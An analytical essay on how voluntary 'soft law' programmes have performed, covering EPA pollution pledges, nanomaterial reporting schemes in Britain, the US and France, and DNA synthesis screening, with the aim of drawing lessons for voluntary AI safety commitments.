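# What the Track Record of Soft Law for Emerging Technologies Predicts for AI

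## What soft law is and how its success can be judged

Soft law consists of codes, standards, guidelines and pledges that set out how organisations should behave but that no government directly enforces. Governments, trade associations and scientific bodies have used it for decades to manage new or hazardous technologies, including nanomaterials, made-to-order DNA and nuclear power. Much of what the developers of the most capable AI models have promised about safety is also soft law, such as promises to test models for dangerous abilities or to publish a policy on what they will do when they find one. The older programmes are evidence about how such promises turn out, but judging them requires first defining success.

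Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, provides a widely used definition of soft law in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He describes it as instruments that set substantive expectations but are not directly enforceable by government. A slogan does not count because it sets no substantive expectations. The definition excludes only direct government enforcement, so an insurer, a journal or a court may still impose consequences for a breach.

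Hard law, by contrast, means mainly statutes, which a legislature passes, and regulations, which agencies write under powers that a statute gives them. Anyone who breaks either risks a fine or a court order. American policy on toxic pollution around 1990 used both hard and soft law. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had announced plans to regulate a list of toxic chemicals under a statute, the Clean Air Act. It then launched 33/50, a voluntary programme for 17 chemicals, most of them already on that list. The programme was named for its goals of cutting pollution from these chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995 (Coglianese and Nash, 2016, *Motivating Without Mandates*). A firm that missed its target broke no law. Over 1,200 firms joined (Innes and Sam, 2008).

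33/50 is an example of a public pledge. A technical standard is a detailed specification. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* gives the clear example of the Wi-Fi standard, which was written by the IEEE, a professional society of engineers. Manufacturers are free to ignore it, but their laptops would not connect to Wi-Fi. Guidelines describe good practice in a field. The top journals will not publish stem-cell research unless the scientists can show that they followed the field's guidelines. A code of conduct sets out how the members of a trade or sector should behave. In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed one for every British organisation that develops or adopts AI, and said it might later become the basis for a statute.

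The forms of soft law overlap, and the vaguer ones are the most common. *Soft law 2.0*, a summary of a database of 634 AI programmes published up to the end of 2019, classes 79% of them as principles or as recommendations and strategies, and only 60 programmes as standards. Governments started about a third of the 634, so soft law includes more than industry self-regulation.

### Why new technologies attract it

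The best-known argument for soft law is speed. Legislatures and agencies take years to make a rule, while a technology can change in months, so the finished rule may fit a product that is no longer sold. Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert used the name "the pacing problem" in the subtitle of a book they edited, which grew out of their "Pacing Project" (ASU News, *Professors co-edit book about lag between technology development, oversight*). Marchant's favourite example is nanotechnology. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalls that some people had insisted 15 years earlier that only hard law would work, and notes that the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology.

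That illustration is weaker than it looks, because a legislature that has done nothing for 15 years may be slow or may have thought that existing law was enough. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, calls the idea that rapid technological change demands rapid lawmaking "widely held, and often wrong". If general rules on negligence or fraud already cover a new product, the gap for soft law to fill is smaller than the pacing argument implies. Soft law is also not always quick. Brookings concedes that standards can take years to write, and bases its case on how easily engineers can revise them afterwards.

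Uncertainty about risks is a second reason to use soft law, and it would hold even if legislatures acted faster. Early in a technology's life, rules are easy to impose, but nobody knows which harms to target. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology and are hard to change. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. A mistaken guideline does less damage than a mistaken statute because the body that issued it can revise it the next year.

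Regulation also has gaps. AI cuts across many industries and agencies, and Marchant lists concerns, from technological unemployment to future superintelligence, that no existing regulator covers. *Governing AI Without Agencies* adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened American agencies even within their own jurisdictions by making their rules easier to challenge. The gaps are wider between countries. Johnson and Bowman (2021), in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions*, observe that treaties take years to negotiate and bind only the states that join, not companies. Their example is the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms, which the United States, Canada and Australia had not ratified. Standards and codes can be adopted across borders without ratification. Marchant also notes that governments hesitate to hold back an industry in which they are competing with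 other countries.

### Marchant's case and the main charge against it

Marchant calls soft law a second-best solution that is often "the only game in town". An organisation can adopt a code quickly and change it without the procedures an agency must follow. Several bodies can try different codes at once, and a code can address any concern its drafters choose to include.

Marchant worries most about soft law's lack of enforcement, and he lists several substitutes. Insurers can refuse cover to firms that ignore a code, and research funders can withhold grants. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a company that publicly adopts a code and then breaks it as having deceived its customers. In an injury case, a court may take a firm's failure to follow a recognised standard as evidence of carelessness. These substitutes are possible but not usual, and about two-thirds of the 634 AI programmes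 had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance. Marchant also admits that AI is a hard case, because companies follow the Wi-Fi standard to keep their products from being worthless, whereas an AI guideline may require a company to give up something profitable.

The main criticism of soft law is that it lets firms look responsible without changing what they do. Marchant reports this criticism, which he calls "whitewashing", along with two related ones. The "good guys" comply while the "bad guys" do not, and the wording is often too general to measure compliance. An American greenhouse gas registry shows how whitewashing can happen. Firms reported their own reductions to the Department of Energy, which did little to check them. According to research that Coglianese and Nash cite, participants reported selectively and claimed reductions while their emissions rose.

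The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that declarations without enforcement can leave people worse off than they would be with no governance, because a false sense of security reduces the political pressure for real regulation. Coglianese and Nash mention the same worry about voluntary environmental programmes.

Marchant and Floridi disagree about what would have happened without soft law. Marchant compares soft law with nothing, because he thinks comprehensive regulation is not available. Floridi compares it with the binding rules that might have followed if the declarations had not reduced demand for them. Either could be right about a particular programme, and one cannot tell which from the text of the code.

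### Six measures

The simplest measure is the *participation rate*, the share of eligible organisations that join. Performance Track, for years the EPA's flagship voluntary programme, rewarded industrial sites for going beyond their legal duties. At its peak in 2008, about 575 of the hundreds of thousands of eligible sites were members.

*Coverage* is the share of the risky activity that falls under the programme, counted in orders, materials or models rather than organisations. For most hazards, coverage is the measure that matters. If nine of ten suppliers join a programme but the tenth fills half of all orders, participation is 90% and coverage is 50%.

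*Compliance* is the share of participants' promises that they have demonstrably kept. It can't be measured for a promise so vague that nobody can say what would break it.

*Credibility* means that outsiders have good reason to believe participants do what they say. It depends largely on verification, which is a check by someone other than the participant, such as an audit, an inspection or a test. Energy Star, the American label for energy-efficient products, had too little credibility for a time. Between 2007 and 2010, the EPA's Inspector General found that the government was relying on manufacturers to certify their own products. Even if all the manufacturers were honest, shoppers had no way of knowing. The agencies later tightened the certification procedure.

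A voluntary expectation *hardens* when it becomes binding through statute, regulation, contract or a condition of funding. This definition is stricter than some writers' use of the term. Marchant suggested in 2019 that hardening might already have begun for AI, because California had adopted a resolution "expressing support" for a set of AI principles. The resolution imposed no obligations, so it does not count as hardening under this definition.

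That leaves *effect*, which is the measure people usually care about and the one they can least often calculate. It is the change in participants' conduct beyond what similar non-participants did over the same period:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (comparable non-participants after − comparable non-participants before)

Economists call this method differences-in-differences. An invented case shows why the second bracket is needed. Fifty factories use the same solvent, and some of it leaks. Forty-five sign a pledge to cut their leaks by 30% within five years, and five do not.

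| Average leak per factory, tonnes a year | Before the pledge | Five years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 factories that signed | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| 5 factories that did not | 20 | 14 | −6 |

Participation is 90%, and compliance is 100% because every signatory has met its target. The effect is zero, because the change was −6 among both signatories and non-signatories, and −6 − (−6) = 0. The price of the solvent doubled in the second year, so every factory manager, signatory or not, repaired valves. A report that gave only the signatories' figures would accurately show a 30% improvement, even though the agreement had no effect.

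*Evaluating the Social Effects of Environmental Leadership Programs* (Borck, Coglianese and Nash, 2008) sets out the data the calculation requires: figures for participants before and after they joined, and figures for a sample of non-participants at the same two times. A survey of members after they have joined provides only one of these four sets of figures. The method also assumes that without the programme the participants would have changed just as the non-participants did. That is a strong assumption to rest on five factories, and if all fifty had signed, there would be no non-participants for comparison. Very high participation therefore makes a programme's effect harder to establish, even though it looks like success, and the problem is worst in an industry with only a handful of firms.

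Coglianese and Nash treat a programme's overall effectiveness as depending on the number of participants and the average effect on each. A programme with many participants therefore achieves nothing if its average effect on them is zero.

### Who volunteers, and why laws follow

Firms choose whether to join a voluntary programme, and those that do may already be the careful ones. In the invented case, the signatories might instead have leaked 10 tonnes a year each both before and after the pledge, while the others leaked 20 tonnes each throughout. No firm would have changed its behaviour, yet an investigator who arrived at the end would find that members leak half as much as outsiders, and might well credit the pledge. Borck and colleagues give a realistic cause for such a difference, which is that senior managers who care about the environment make a site more likely to join and also more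 likely to do well whether or not it joins.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Coglianese and Nash report that firms in voluntary environmental programmes tended to be larger than non-participants, release more toxic chemicals and face more regulation. Such firms have the most to gain from a friendly regulator, and Innes and Sam found evidence that 33/50 members joined expecting lighter scrutiny and received it. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that volunteers are better behaved and discount all their records by a standard amount.

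Comparing changes rather than levels accounts for fixed differences between firms, but not for firms that join because they are already improving. The 33/50 programme shows the problem. The EPA closed it in 1996 and declared that emissions of the 17 chemicals had fallen by half. But it had measured the fall from 1988, so cuts that firms made before the programme began counted towards the goal. Among the studies that Coglianese and Nash review, one by Khanna and Damon attributed a reduction of about 28% over the first three years to participation. A later one by Vidovic and Khanna found that most of the reductions came before the programme started, which suggests that firms joined to claim credit for work already done. Gamper-Rabindran found that the benefit in the chemical industry disappeared after excluding two ozone-depleting substances that binding rules required firms to phase out anyway.

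Unlike many programmes, 33/50 left enough data to debate its effect. Governments rarely record a baseline before a programme begins, and comparable figures for non-participants are even rarer. Coglianese and Nash, in *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, say that the EPA could never show that Performance Track led to any improvement that companies would not have made anyway. The programme may still have had an effect, but for many programmes the effect is unknown, and high participation or compliance cannot substitute for evidence of it.

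Hardening, the turning of soft law into binding law, is easier to observe than soft law's effect but harder to interpret. A legislature may turn a voluntary code into law because the code failed, with too few firms joining or too many ignoring it, or because the code let people find out which rules work and get used to them. Floridi gives an example of each. Decades of non-binding frameworks on data protection shaped the content of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. In the digital industry, repeated failure to enforce self-regulation unintentionally allowed companies to do nothing, and hard law followed. The absence of a law is just as ambiguous. Video game publishers created their own rating system to keep the government out, and the lack of a statute is a sign of success if such a system works but part of the failure if everyone ignores it.

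In hindsight, a law that copies the wording of a voluntary code suggests that the code prepared the way for it, and a law that follows years of poor participation suggests that the code failed, though a single programme can show both. For judging an instrument in advance, Floridi offers four signs that it is a step towards binding law rather than a replacement for it: a review or expiry date, an explicit link to a coming law with a timetable, duties assigned to identifiable actors, and some obligation to monitor or report. He thinks an instrument with none of these is almost certainly a replacement. Even an instrument with all four can fail to lead to binding law if political will fades.

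## Nanomaterials: voluntary reporting in Britain and the United States, mandatory reporting in France

Nanomaterials are substances with structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across. A human hair is 80,000 to 100,000 nanometres wide, according to the EPA's *Fact Sheet*. Firms make nanomaterials because a substance can be stronger, lighter or more reactive at this scale than in larger pieces. In February 2008 the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, had an inventory of 606 consumer products that their makers claimed, or seemed to claim, contained nanomaterials.

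The worry was that a substance harmless in bulk might be harmful at the nanoscale. Carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, attracted particular suspicion because they physically resemble asbestos fibres. In 2008 the University of Edinburgh published research in which certain nanotubes, injected into the abdominal cavities of mice, produced reactions similar to those from some types of asbestos. This did not prove that nanotubes would harm people as asbestos does. The UK Government (2009), which described the research in a reply to an advisory commission, knew of no actual harm from any nanomaterial.

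Regulators knew little about who was making nanomaterials, largely because of how chemical law worked. Under the American Toxic Substances Control Act, a firm must notify the EPA before it manufactures a new chemical, and the EPA uses molecular identity to decide whether a chemical is new. Titanium dioxide has the same molecular identity at any particle size, so a firm could start selling it at the nanoscale without notifying the EPA. Carbon nanotubes did count as new, but so many manufacturers were confused about this that the EPA published a clarifying notice in October 2008. The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, required a firm to register a substance only if it made or imported at least one tonne a year, which is a large amount for a nanomaterial.

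Governments therefore had to ask firms for information. In August 2006 the British environment ministry, Defra (2006), conceded that there was "very little evidence" about the risks. Several organisations it had consulted wanted compulsory reporting from the outset. Defra replied that it had too little evidence to justify a compulsory scheme and would gather more through a voluntary one. The reasoning was circular, because firms held most of the evidence that Defra wanted before it would compel them to report.

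### Britain's Voluntary Reporting Scheme

Defra launched the scheme in September 2006 and planned to run it for two years. It wanted data on engineered nanomaterials that were "free", meaning not locked inside a solid, and had at least two dimensions of up to 200 nanometres. It set no minimum quantity, and it invited universities and waste handlers to report as well as manufacturers, importers and commercial users. The reporting form was long, but Defra said it would welcome partial responses and didn't ask anyone to do new animal tests. It promised to keep the data confidential and to publish a general update every quarter. At the launch the minister, Lord Rooker, called it "critical" that as many organisations as possible take part, according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*.

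Defra's voluntary scheme drew few submissions. It had received six by the second quarterly update, in April 2007, four from industry and two from academia. Three more firms had reported by the summer. The total stayed at nine through the next three updates, in September and December 2007 and May 2008. The seventh update gave 11, and in June 2009 the government put the final figure at 13.

Nobody knows how many British organisations were eligible, so the participation rate cannot be calculated. But more of the industry commented on the scheme than used it. Fifteen firms and trade associations had replied to Defra's consultation on whether and how to run the scheme, which then received 13 submissions, at least two of them not from firms.

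*Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007) reports that firms told Defra they were unsure what the scheme covered, lacked the resources to take part, and were concerned about confidentiality. In July 2007 a government advisory committee on hazardous substances concluded that better guidance documents would raise participation (Bergeson, 2007, *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance*). Defra began rewriting the guidance and planned a letter to industry and researchers restating the scheme's importance. In the spring of 2008 it also began a telephone survey of companies and researchers, and offered advice by phone or a site visit to anyone who wanted to report, according to *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008).

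All this help brought in four more submissions at most, so unclear guidance was probably not the main obstacle. A simpler explanation is that firms had little to gain from reporting. It meant spending staff time on a long form and putting trade secrets at some risk. Firms that did not report could free-ride, sharing in any credit the industry earned without doing the work or taking the risk. Defra had said it would act quickly if it found that more controls were needed. The scheme also had an expiry date, which is one of Floridi's signs of a step towards binding law, but Defra had no draft rule ready to replace it.

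The low response to the voluntary scheme did not persuade the government to make reporting mandatory. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, recommended that Defra do so. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, gave the same advice, which it records in *S&T Committee (Lords): Nanotechnologies and food*. In its 2009 reply, the government preferred to revise the earlier scheme, and said it would reconsider a mandatory one if it tried a voluntary scheme again and industry did not respond. In March 2010 it was still promising to "explore" a new reporting scheme with a broader scope.

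### The EPA's Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program

The United States started its voluntary programme later than Britain and put more effort into it. The EPA had held its first public meeting on the programme in June 2005, and a committee of outside advisers sent it a design that November. According to Richard Denison, a committee member and scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American environmental group, the committee urged the agency to draft mandatory reporting rules alongside the programme as a backstop and to limit the basic reporting stage to six months. The EPA asked for reports within six months, but it kept the programme open after that and did not develop the backstop.

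The programme opened in January 2008 with two tiers. In the Basic Program, firms were to submit what they already knew about their nanomaterials, including physical and chemical properties, hazards, uses, workers' exposure and risk management. In the In-Depth Program, they were to sponsor new tests on a few representative materials under a plan agreed with the EPA. The Basic Program required some paperwork, but the new tests could be expensive and might reveal problems with a firm's own product.

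The EPA approached over 150 companies and 11 trade associations through letters, phone calls and meetings, and its staff presented at more than 30 conferences and other events. The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) records that 16 companies and associations had reported by the July deadline. By 8 December 2008 the number was 29, covering 123 materials, and seven more companies had promised to report. If all 29 were among those the EPA had approached, the response rate was at most 18%. The eligible population was larger than the EPA's contact list, so the participation rate across that population was lower.

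Four companies had joined the testing tier, each offering carbon nanotubes or another carbon nanoparticle. None of the large chemical firms in the first tier, such as BASF, Dow and DuPont, had joined. After nearly a year of recruiting, the EPA reasonably concluded that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

### How much of the market the reports covered

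The EPA also tried to estimate the programme's coverage, and its method needs some unpacking because the answer depends heavily on what one counts.

The EPA defined a chemical by its molecular identity and a nanoscale material as a particular form of a chemical, so particles of one type of titanium dioxide at 10 nanometres and at 20 nanometres are two materials but one chemical. To estimate what was on the market, the EPA combined the submissions with the Wilson Center's inventory of consumer products and a catalogue of nanomaterials for sale kept by the company Nanowerk. It treated a chemical as probably commercial if Nanowerk listed at least five product forms of it, or if at least one product in the Wilson Center's inventory seemed to contain it.

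This gave 91 chemicals that firms were probably making commercially at the nanoscale. The submissions included 28 of them, but for 13 of those, firms had reported only materials for research and development. Firms had therefore reported only 15 of the 91 to the programme as commercial products.

| What is counted | Total | In the submissions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanomaterials on an international priority list for testing | 14 | 12 | 86% |
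| Chemicals probably made commercially at the nanoscale, reported in any form | 91 | 28 | 31% |
| The same chemicals, reported as commercial products | 91 | 15 | 16% |
| Existing chemicals found at the nanoscale, including those only in research | 234 | 34 | 15% |
| Individual nanomaterials probably on sale | over 1,000 | not stated | about 10% |

The priority list in the first row came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that was coordinating safety tests. A type of material counted as covered if any firm reported any version of it, so 86% is the most generous figure available. The last row is the least generous because every particle size and shape counts separately. It is also the most relevant row for a regulator, since nanomaterials are a concern because their size and shape can change how a substance behaves.

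None of these figures is precise. The EPA included foreign suppliers and some products outside its chemicals law, such as cosmetics, which made the total too high. It left out carbon nanotubes because they were legally new chemicals, and the Nanowerk database had no nanoclays, which made the total too low. The comparison also stopped at 1 September 2008, when 21 companies and associations had reported on 106 materials. The 17 materials that arrived by December could have added less than two percentage points to the last row. Even if the true number of commercial chemicals had been half of 91, submissions covering the same 28 would have missed more than a third.

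### Why the EPA called it a success

The EPA wrote in its report on the programme, "Based on the current interim results, the NMSP can be considered successful". EDF's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) disputed this, taking nearly all its evidence from the EPA's own report.

The EPA compared what it knew after the programme with what it had known before. It had obtained data that would otherwise have taken at least a year to collect, and it knew more about how firms protected their workers and which materials were still in the laboratory. It also said that the programme had helped it identify several companies that should have filed legal notices for their carbon nanotubes and fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules), though this was unlikely to encourage other firms to volunteer.

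EDF compared the submissions with the nanomaterials in commerce and concluded that the programme had missed about nine in ten of them and six in seven of the underlying chemicals. It added that firms had provided data on toxicity, or on what happens to the material in the environment, for at most a few percent of nanomaterials, and had kept much of the rest from the public as confidential business information. The EPA could not tell whether a participant had reported all its materials or only some, so compliance was unknown even for the 29 that joined.

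EDF had the better argument. In 2005 the outside advisers had proposed that the EPA judge the programme by, among other things, its participation rate and the amount and quality of the information it produced. The EPA's interim report listed both as needing improvement. The programme's stated purpose was to provide a firmer scientific basis for regulation. Yet in April 2009, three months after calling the programme successful, the EPA said the data were not robust enough to support general conclusions about the hazards of nanomaterials, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Reaction to lack of industry data contributions*.

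The programme had some value as an experiment. It gave the EPA a documented estimate of how little information firms would volunteer, which the agency later used to justify a binding rule. But the programme did not need to stay open for two years to do this, and the advisers had suggested a way to run it without losing time.

### A research code and a risk framework

Two other voluntary instruments from the same years tried to change what organisations did with nanomaterials, a more ambitious aim than collecting information. In February 2008 the European Commission recommended a code of conduct for nanotechnology research. It addressed the recommendation to member states and did not ask laboratories to sign a pledge, so there is no list of signatories from which to calculate a participation rate. Evidence of the code's effect on laboratories is also lacking.

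The chemical company DuPont and EDF, then called Environmental Defense, published a framework in 2007 for assessing the risks of a nanomaterial from manufacture to disposal. The EPA's *Non-Confidential Submissions under the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* lists "Nanomaterial Risk Assessment Worksheets" from DuPont, including one of 52 pages on a light stabiliser. These worksheets probably follow the framework, which would show that DuPont used it, but not that its competitors did. EDF's part in creating the framework makes it harder to dismiss the group's attack on the EPA as hostility to voluntary measures in general.

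### France's compulsory register

Other governments were moving towards mandatory reporting while the American programme was still recruiting. Canada was preparing a mandatory survey by the end of 2008. France went further and set up a permanent register, R-Nano, with annual reporting from 2013. Any firm that makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form must declare its identity, quantity and use.

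In the first round, which closed in June 2013, 933 organisations submitted 3,409 declarations, according to Food Packaging Forum's *France*. Officials removed nearly a fifth of these as erroneous, leaving 2,776 to analyse. The number of declarations rose to 10,417 in 2014 and 14,584 in 2015 (National Law Review's *French Ministry Publishes Report on Nanomaterial Registrations Received in 2015* (2016) gives all three years). Many firms probably missed the first round because they did not know about the duty or did not realise that it applied to them, since the French market is unlikely to have quadrupled in two years. The legal obligation therefore probably did not bring full compliance at once.

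The 14,584 French declarations and the 123 American materials count different things, so the hundredfold difference between them doesn't measure how much better the law worked. French distributors have to report, so a manufacturer and several resellers may all declare the same material. Most of the first year's declarations came from importers, distributors and firms that both used and distributed a material. The 100-gram threshold also covers research laboratories and small traders that would fall below a one-tonne threshold such as REACH's. Firms report every year, so a material that stays on the market adds to the total each time.

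The number of different substances is a fairer comparison, though still approximate because the definitions differ. The first French round covered between 243 and 422 substances, while the American submissions had covered 58 chemicals by December 2008, in a much larger economy. The gap in participation is too wide for differences in counting to explain, since even a tenth of the 933 French declarants would be more than three times the 29 American participants.

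The French agency for food, environmental and occupational health, ANSES, manages the register and reviewed the 52,000 reports it received between 2013 and 2017. ANSES's *Nanomaterials* (2020) found that 90% of the data characterising the materials were unusable. These data covered properties such as particle size, surface area and surface charge, which distinguish a nanomaterial from the ordinary chemical. Only 10% of the reports gave correct information on use. The register could therefore show that a firm handled a nanoscale material, and roughly how much of it, but it usually didn't contain enough information to assess the risk.

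ANSES put much of the blame on exemptions that the government had granted at the start to help firms get used to the system. These gave firms flexibility in what they declared and were still in place years later. ANSES wanted to end them, and it suggested that the authorities consider a system for verifying the quality of the data. France had made reporting compulsory without an adequate check on what firms reported. Strict confidentiality rules also kept much of the information from researchers and public health bodies that might have spotted the errors.

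The mandate therefore did much to solve the problem of participation but left the problem of quality mostly unsolved. These cases can't establish whether companies supply better data voluntarily than under a mandate. The EPA did not assess the usefulness or completeness of the American submissions in its interim report, so there is no comparable figure for the 90%.

### The American rule of 2017

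In its January 2009 report, the EPA said it would consider using its legal powers to fill the gaps. It proposed a reporting rule, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2015), in April 2015 and issued the final version in January 2017, nine years after launching the voluntary programme. EDF (2017) blamed the delay on opposition from industry and other parts of the federal government "at every step". EDF was a party to the dispute, but eight years is a long time to turn an existing questionnaire into a rule under an existing statute.

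This was hardening in the strict sense. In the supporting documents, the EPA (2017) justified the rule partly on the grounds that the voluntary programme had captured no more than about 10% of commercial nanomaterials, and it excused firms from resubmitting information they had already given under the programme. Marchant's 2021 remark that the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology therefore needs qualifying. A binding federal rule specific to nanomaterials had been in effect since August 2017, although it required only that firms report information.

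The rule requires roughly the same information that was requested under the Basic Program. Manufacturers and processors must report once on each nanoscale form of a chemical, giving its identity, production volume, uses, workers' exposure and any health and safety data. They need to report only what they know or can reasonably find out. The rule does not require new tests, so it made the programme's first tier mandatory but left out the second, where voluntary participation had been weakest.

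The EPA forecast 3,129 reports in the first three years, from 165 manufacturers and 2,186 processors. When it later applied to renew the rule's paperwork, it had to disclose the actual response. According to the EPA's *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)*, only 37 firms had reported since 2017. That is 1.6% of the number of firms forecast, and only eight more than the 29 companies and associations that had come forward voluntarily by the end of 2008. Between September 2020 and August 2023 the agency received 27 reports. It cut its estimate of future reports from 285 a year to nine.

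The forecast may have been far too high. Exemptions must also account for some of the difference, since the rule excuses some small firms and any material that a firm has submitted for review as a new chemical since 2005. But the EPA wrote those exemptions and presumably allowed for them in its forecast. Many firms may also have failed to comply, either because they never heard of the rule or because they thought nobody would check. The EPA attributed its lower estimate to counting actual submissions instead of expected ones, which does not explain the gap.

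About 25 times as many organisations reported in France's first round as reported under the American rule in its first six years. Both schemes were compulsory, so compulsion alone cannot explain the difference. France requires reports every year and includes distributors, while the American rule requires a firm to report only once per material.

The EPA has had far more success with another legal duty, which requires firms to submit new chemicals for review. Since January 2005 firms have submitted over 275 nanomaterials for this review, and in some cases the agency has required protective equipment, limited releases into the environment or ordered the kind of testing that only four companies had volunteered to discuss. Firms have a commercial reason to file because they cannot legally manufacture a new chemical until the review is complete, whereas a firm that ignores the 2017 rule can keep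 selling its product until the EPA finds out.

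## DNA synthesis: voluntary screening of orders since 2009

The nanomaterial programmes asked firms for information, but companies that make DNA to order took on the costlier duty of investigating their customers and sometimes turning away a sale.

A researcher who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence, written as letters that stand for the molecule's chemical units, to a company that makes the DNA and ships it. According to *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), a paper from the US biotechnology commission NSCEB, researchers around the world place orders with dozens of suppliers every week. Orders range from short strands, called oligonucleotides, to whole genes. Some laboratories instead buy a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on the premises. Biologists use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and treatments.

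A virus's genome is also a sequence, and many viral genomes are public. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook in New York reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from any live virus. In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* bought a very short piece of the smallpox genome, chosen to be as harmless as possible, and found that many suppliers did not always check what they sold. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how such episodes pushed companies and the government towards screening. There is still no known case of a bioweapon built from synthetic DNA, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

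To screen an order, a company uses software to compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and it confirms who the customer is. If the sequence raises a concern, the company looks into the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many of these orders go ahead, because a customer such as a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to want part of a dangerous virus.

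### The consortium and its protocol

Some suppliers were screening orders before any government asked them to, but in 2009 the industry nearly settled on a weaker standard. A group of German firms had drafted a code of conduct that relied on human experts to interpret screening results, which was expensive. That summer GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed a cheaper method in which software would compare orders with a prepared list, without human review. Critics objected that this would catch less than many firms' existing methods. By September the two companies had withdrawn the proposal.

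In November 2009 both companies joined Blue Heron Biotechnology, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its common protocol was much closer to the German code. Members compare every order with a database of regulated pathogens and with at least one public reference database. They also check the protein that the DNA would produce. A human expert reviews each match and accepts the order, accepts it after further checks on the customer, or rejects it. Members check customers' names against official lists, and anyone ordering a sequence from a regulated pathogen must explain what it is for. Members keep screening records for eight years.

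The founders had commercial reasons for doing this. GeneArt's chief executive wrote at the time that the industry's growth depended on "an impeccable safety record", according to Mother Jones' *The DNA of Deadly Pathogens Is Easy to Obtain*. An earlier consortium, with three of the same firms as members, had also hoped to influence regulation before an accident provoked a badly drafted law. They had in mind a 2004 statute that made it a serious crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, and defined the virus so broadly that suppliers feared breaking the law by accident.

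The protocol is far more precise than most soft law. An auditor could check whether a member had kept its records or sent a match to an expert. But the consortium has relied on its members' word. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs the synthetic DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, writes that companies agreed on how to behave and "asked one another to comply".

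### The government's guidance

In December 2006 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the US government mandate common screening standards and require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that met them. A working group of federal agencies chose voluntary guidance instead. It reasoned that guidance would be easier to revise than a law as the science changed, and would not require the government to build a regulatory apparatus.

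The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the guidance in October 2010. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, no other national government had published similar guidance. HHS asked suppliers of double-stranded DNA to verify their customers, look for warning signs and screen for sequences from pathogens and toxins that American law already controlled. It asked suppliers to contact the FBI if they could not resolve a concern. Some people in the industry complained that companies were already meeting a higher standard.

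HHS had promised to review the guidance regularly, but it made no concerted effort until 2018. That effort lapsed, resumed in 2020 and produced a final revision in October 2023, 13 years after the original. The consortium updated its protocol in 2017, 2020 and 2024. The main argument for voluntary guidance is that it is easy to revise, which was true of the industry's protocol but not of the government's guidance.

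The 2023 revision greatly expanded the guidance but kept it voluntary. It added RNA and single-stranded DNA, and cut the length of the shortest sequence suppliers should be able to detect from 200 units to 50. Sequences of concern had been limited to those from listed pathogens, and now included any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The revision also made recommendations to research institutions, resellers and the makers of benchtop synthesis machines.

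### Eighty per cent of capacity, but not of suppliers

The consortium's best-known statistic is that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This figure dates from the founding announcement, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, when the consortium had only five members. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, put the number of gene synthesis companies worldwide at 40 to 50. Participation was therefore 10% to 13% of companies, while coverage was about 80% of capacity.

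The consortium gave the same figure years later in a statement that SynBioBeta published. By 2026 there were roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, according to IFP. New members may have kept the consortium's share steady as the market grew, but the figure is the consortium's own estimate. It also measures members' production capacity, which may differ from their sales. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from EBRC, a research consortium for engineering biology, says nobody knows what percentage of commercial synthetic DNA has been screened. EBRC thinks that most of it probably has been, with a "nontrivial amount" coming from companies that screen badly or not at all.

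*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders and the smaller ones did so inconsistently. No one has published what share of the 200 suppliers screen.

The share of suppliers that screen orders matters more here than in most industries. If factories responsible for 80% of a pollutant agree to control it, their emissions do not move to the other factories. But someone who wants DNA for a weapon can choose a supplier that does not screen. Screening 80% of orders may therefore protect the public very little if nearly all of those orders come from honest laboratories.

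### Why companies asked for regulation

Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally requires a supplier to turn down a sale. Gammack points out that a supplier that skips screening may win the order. This is worse than ordinary free riding because the free rider can also take customers from suppliers that screen.

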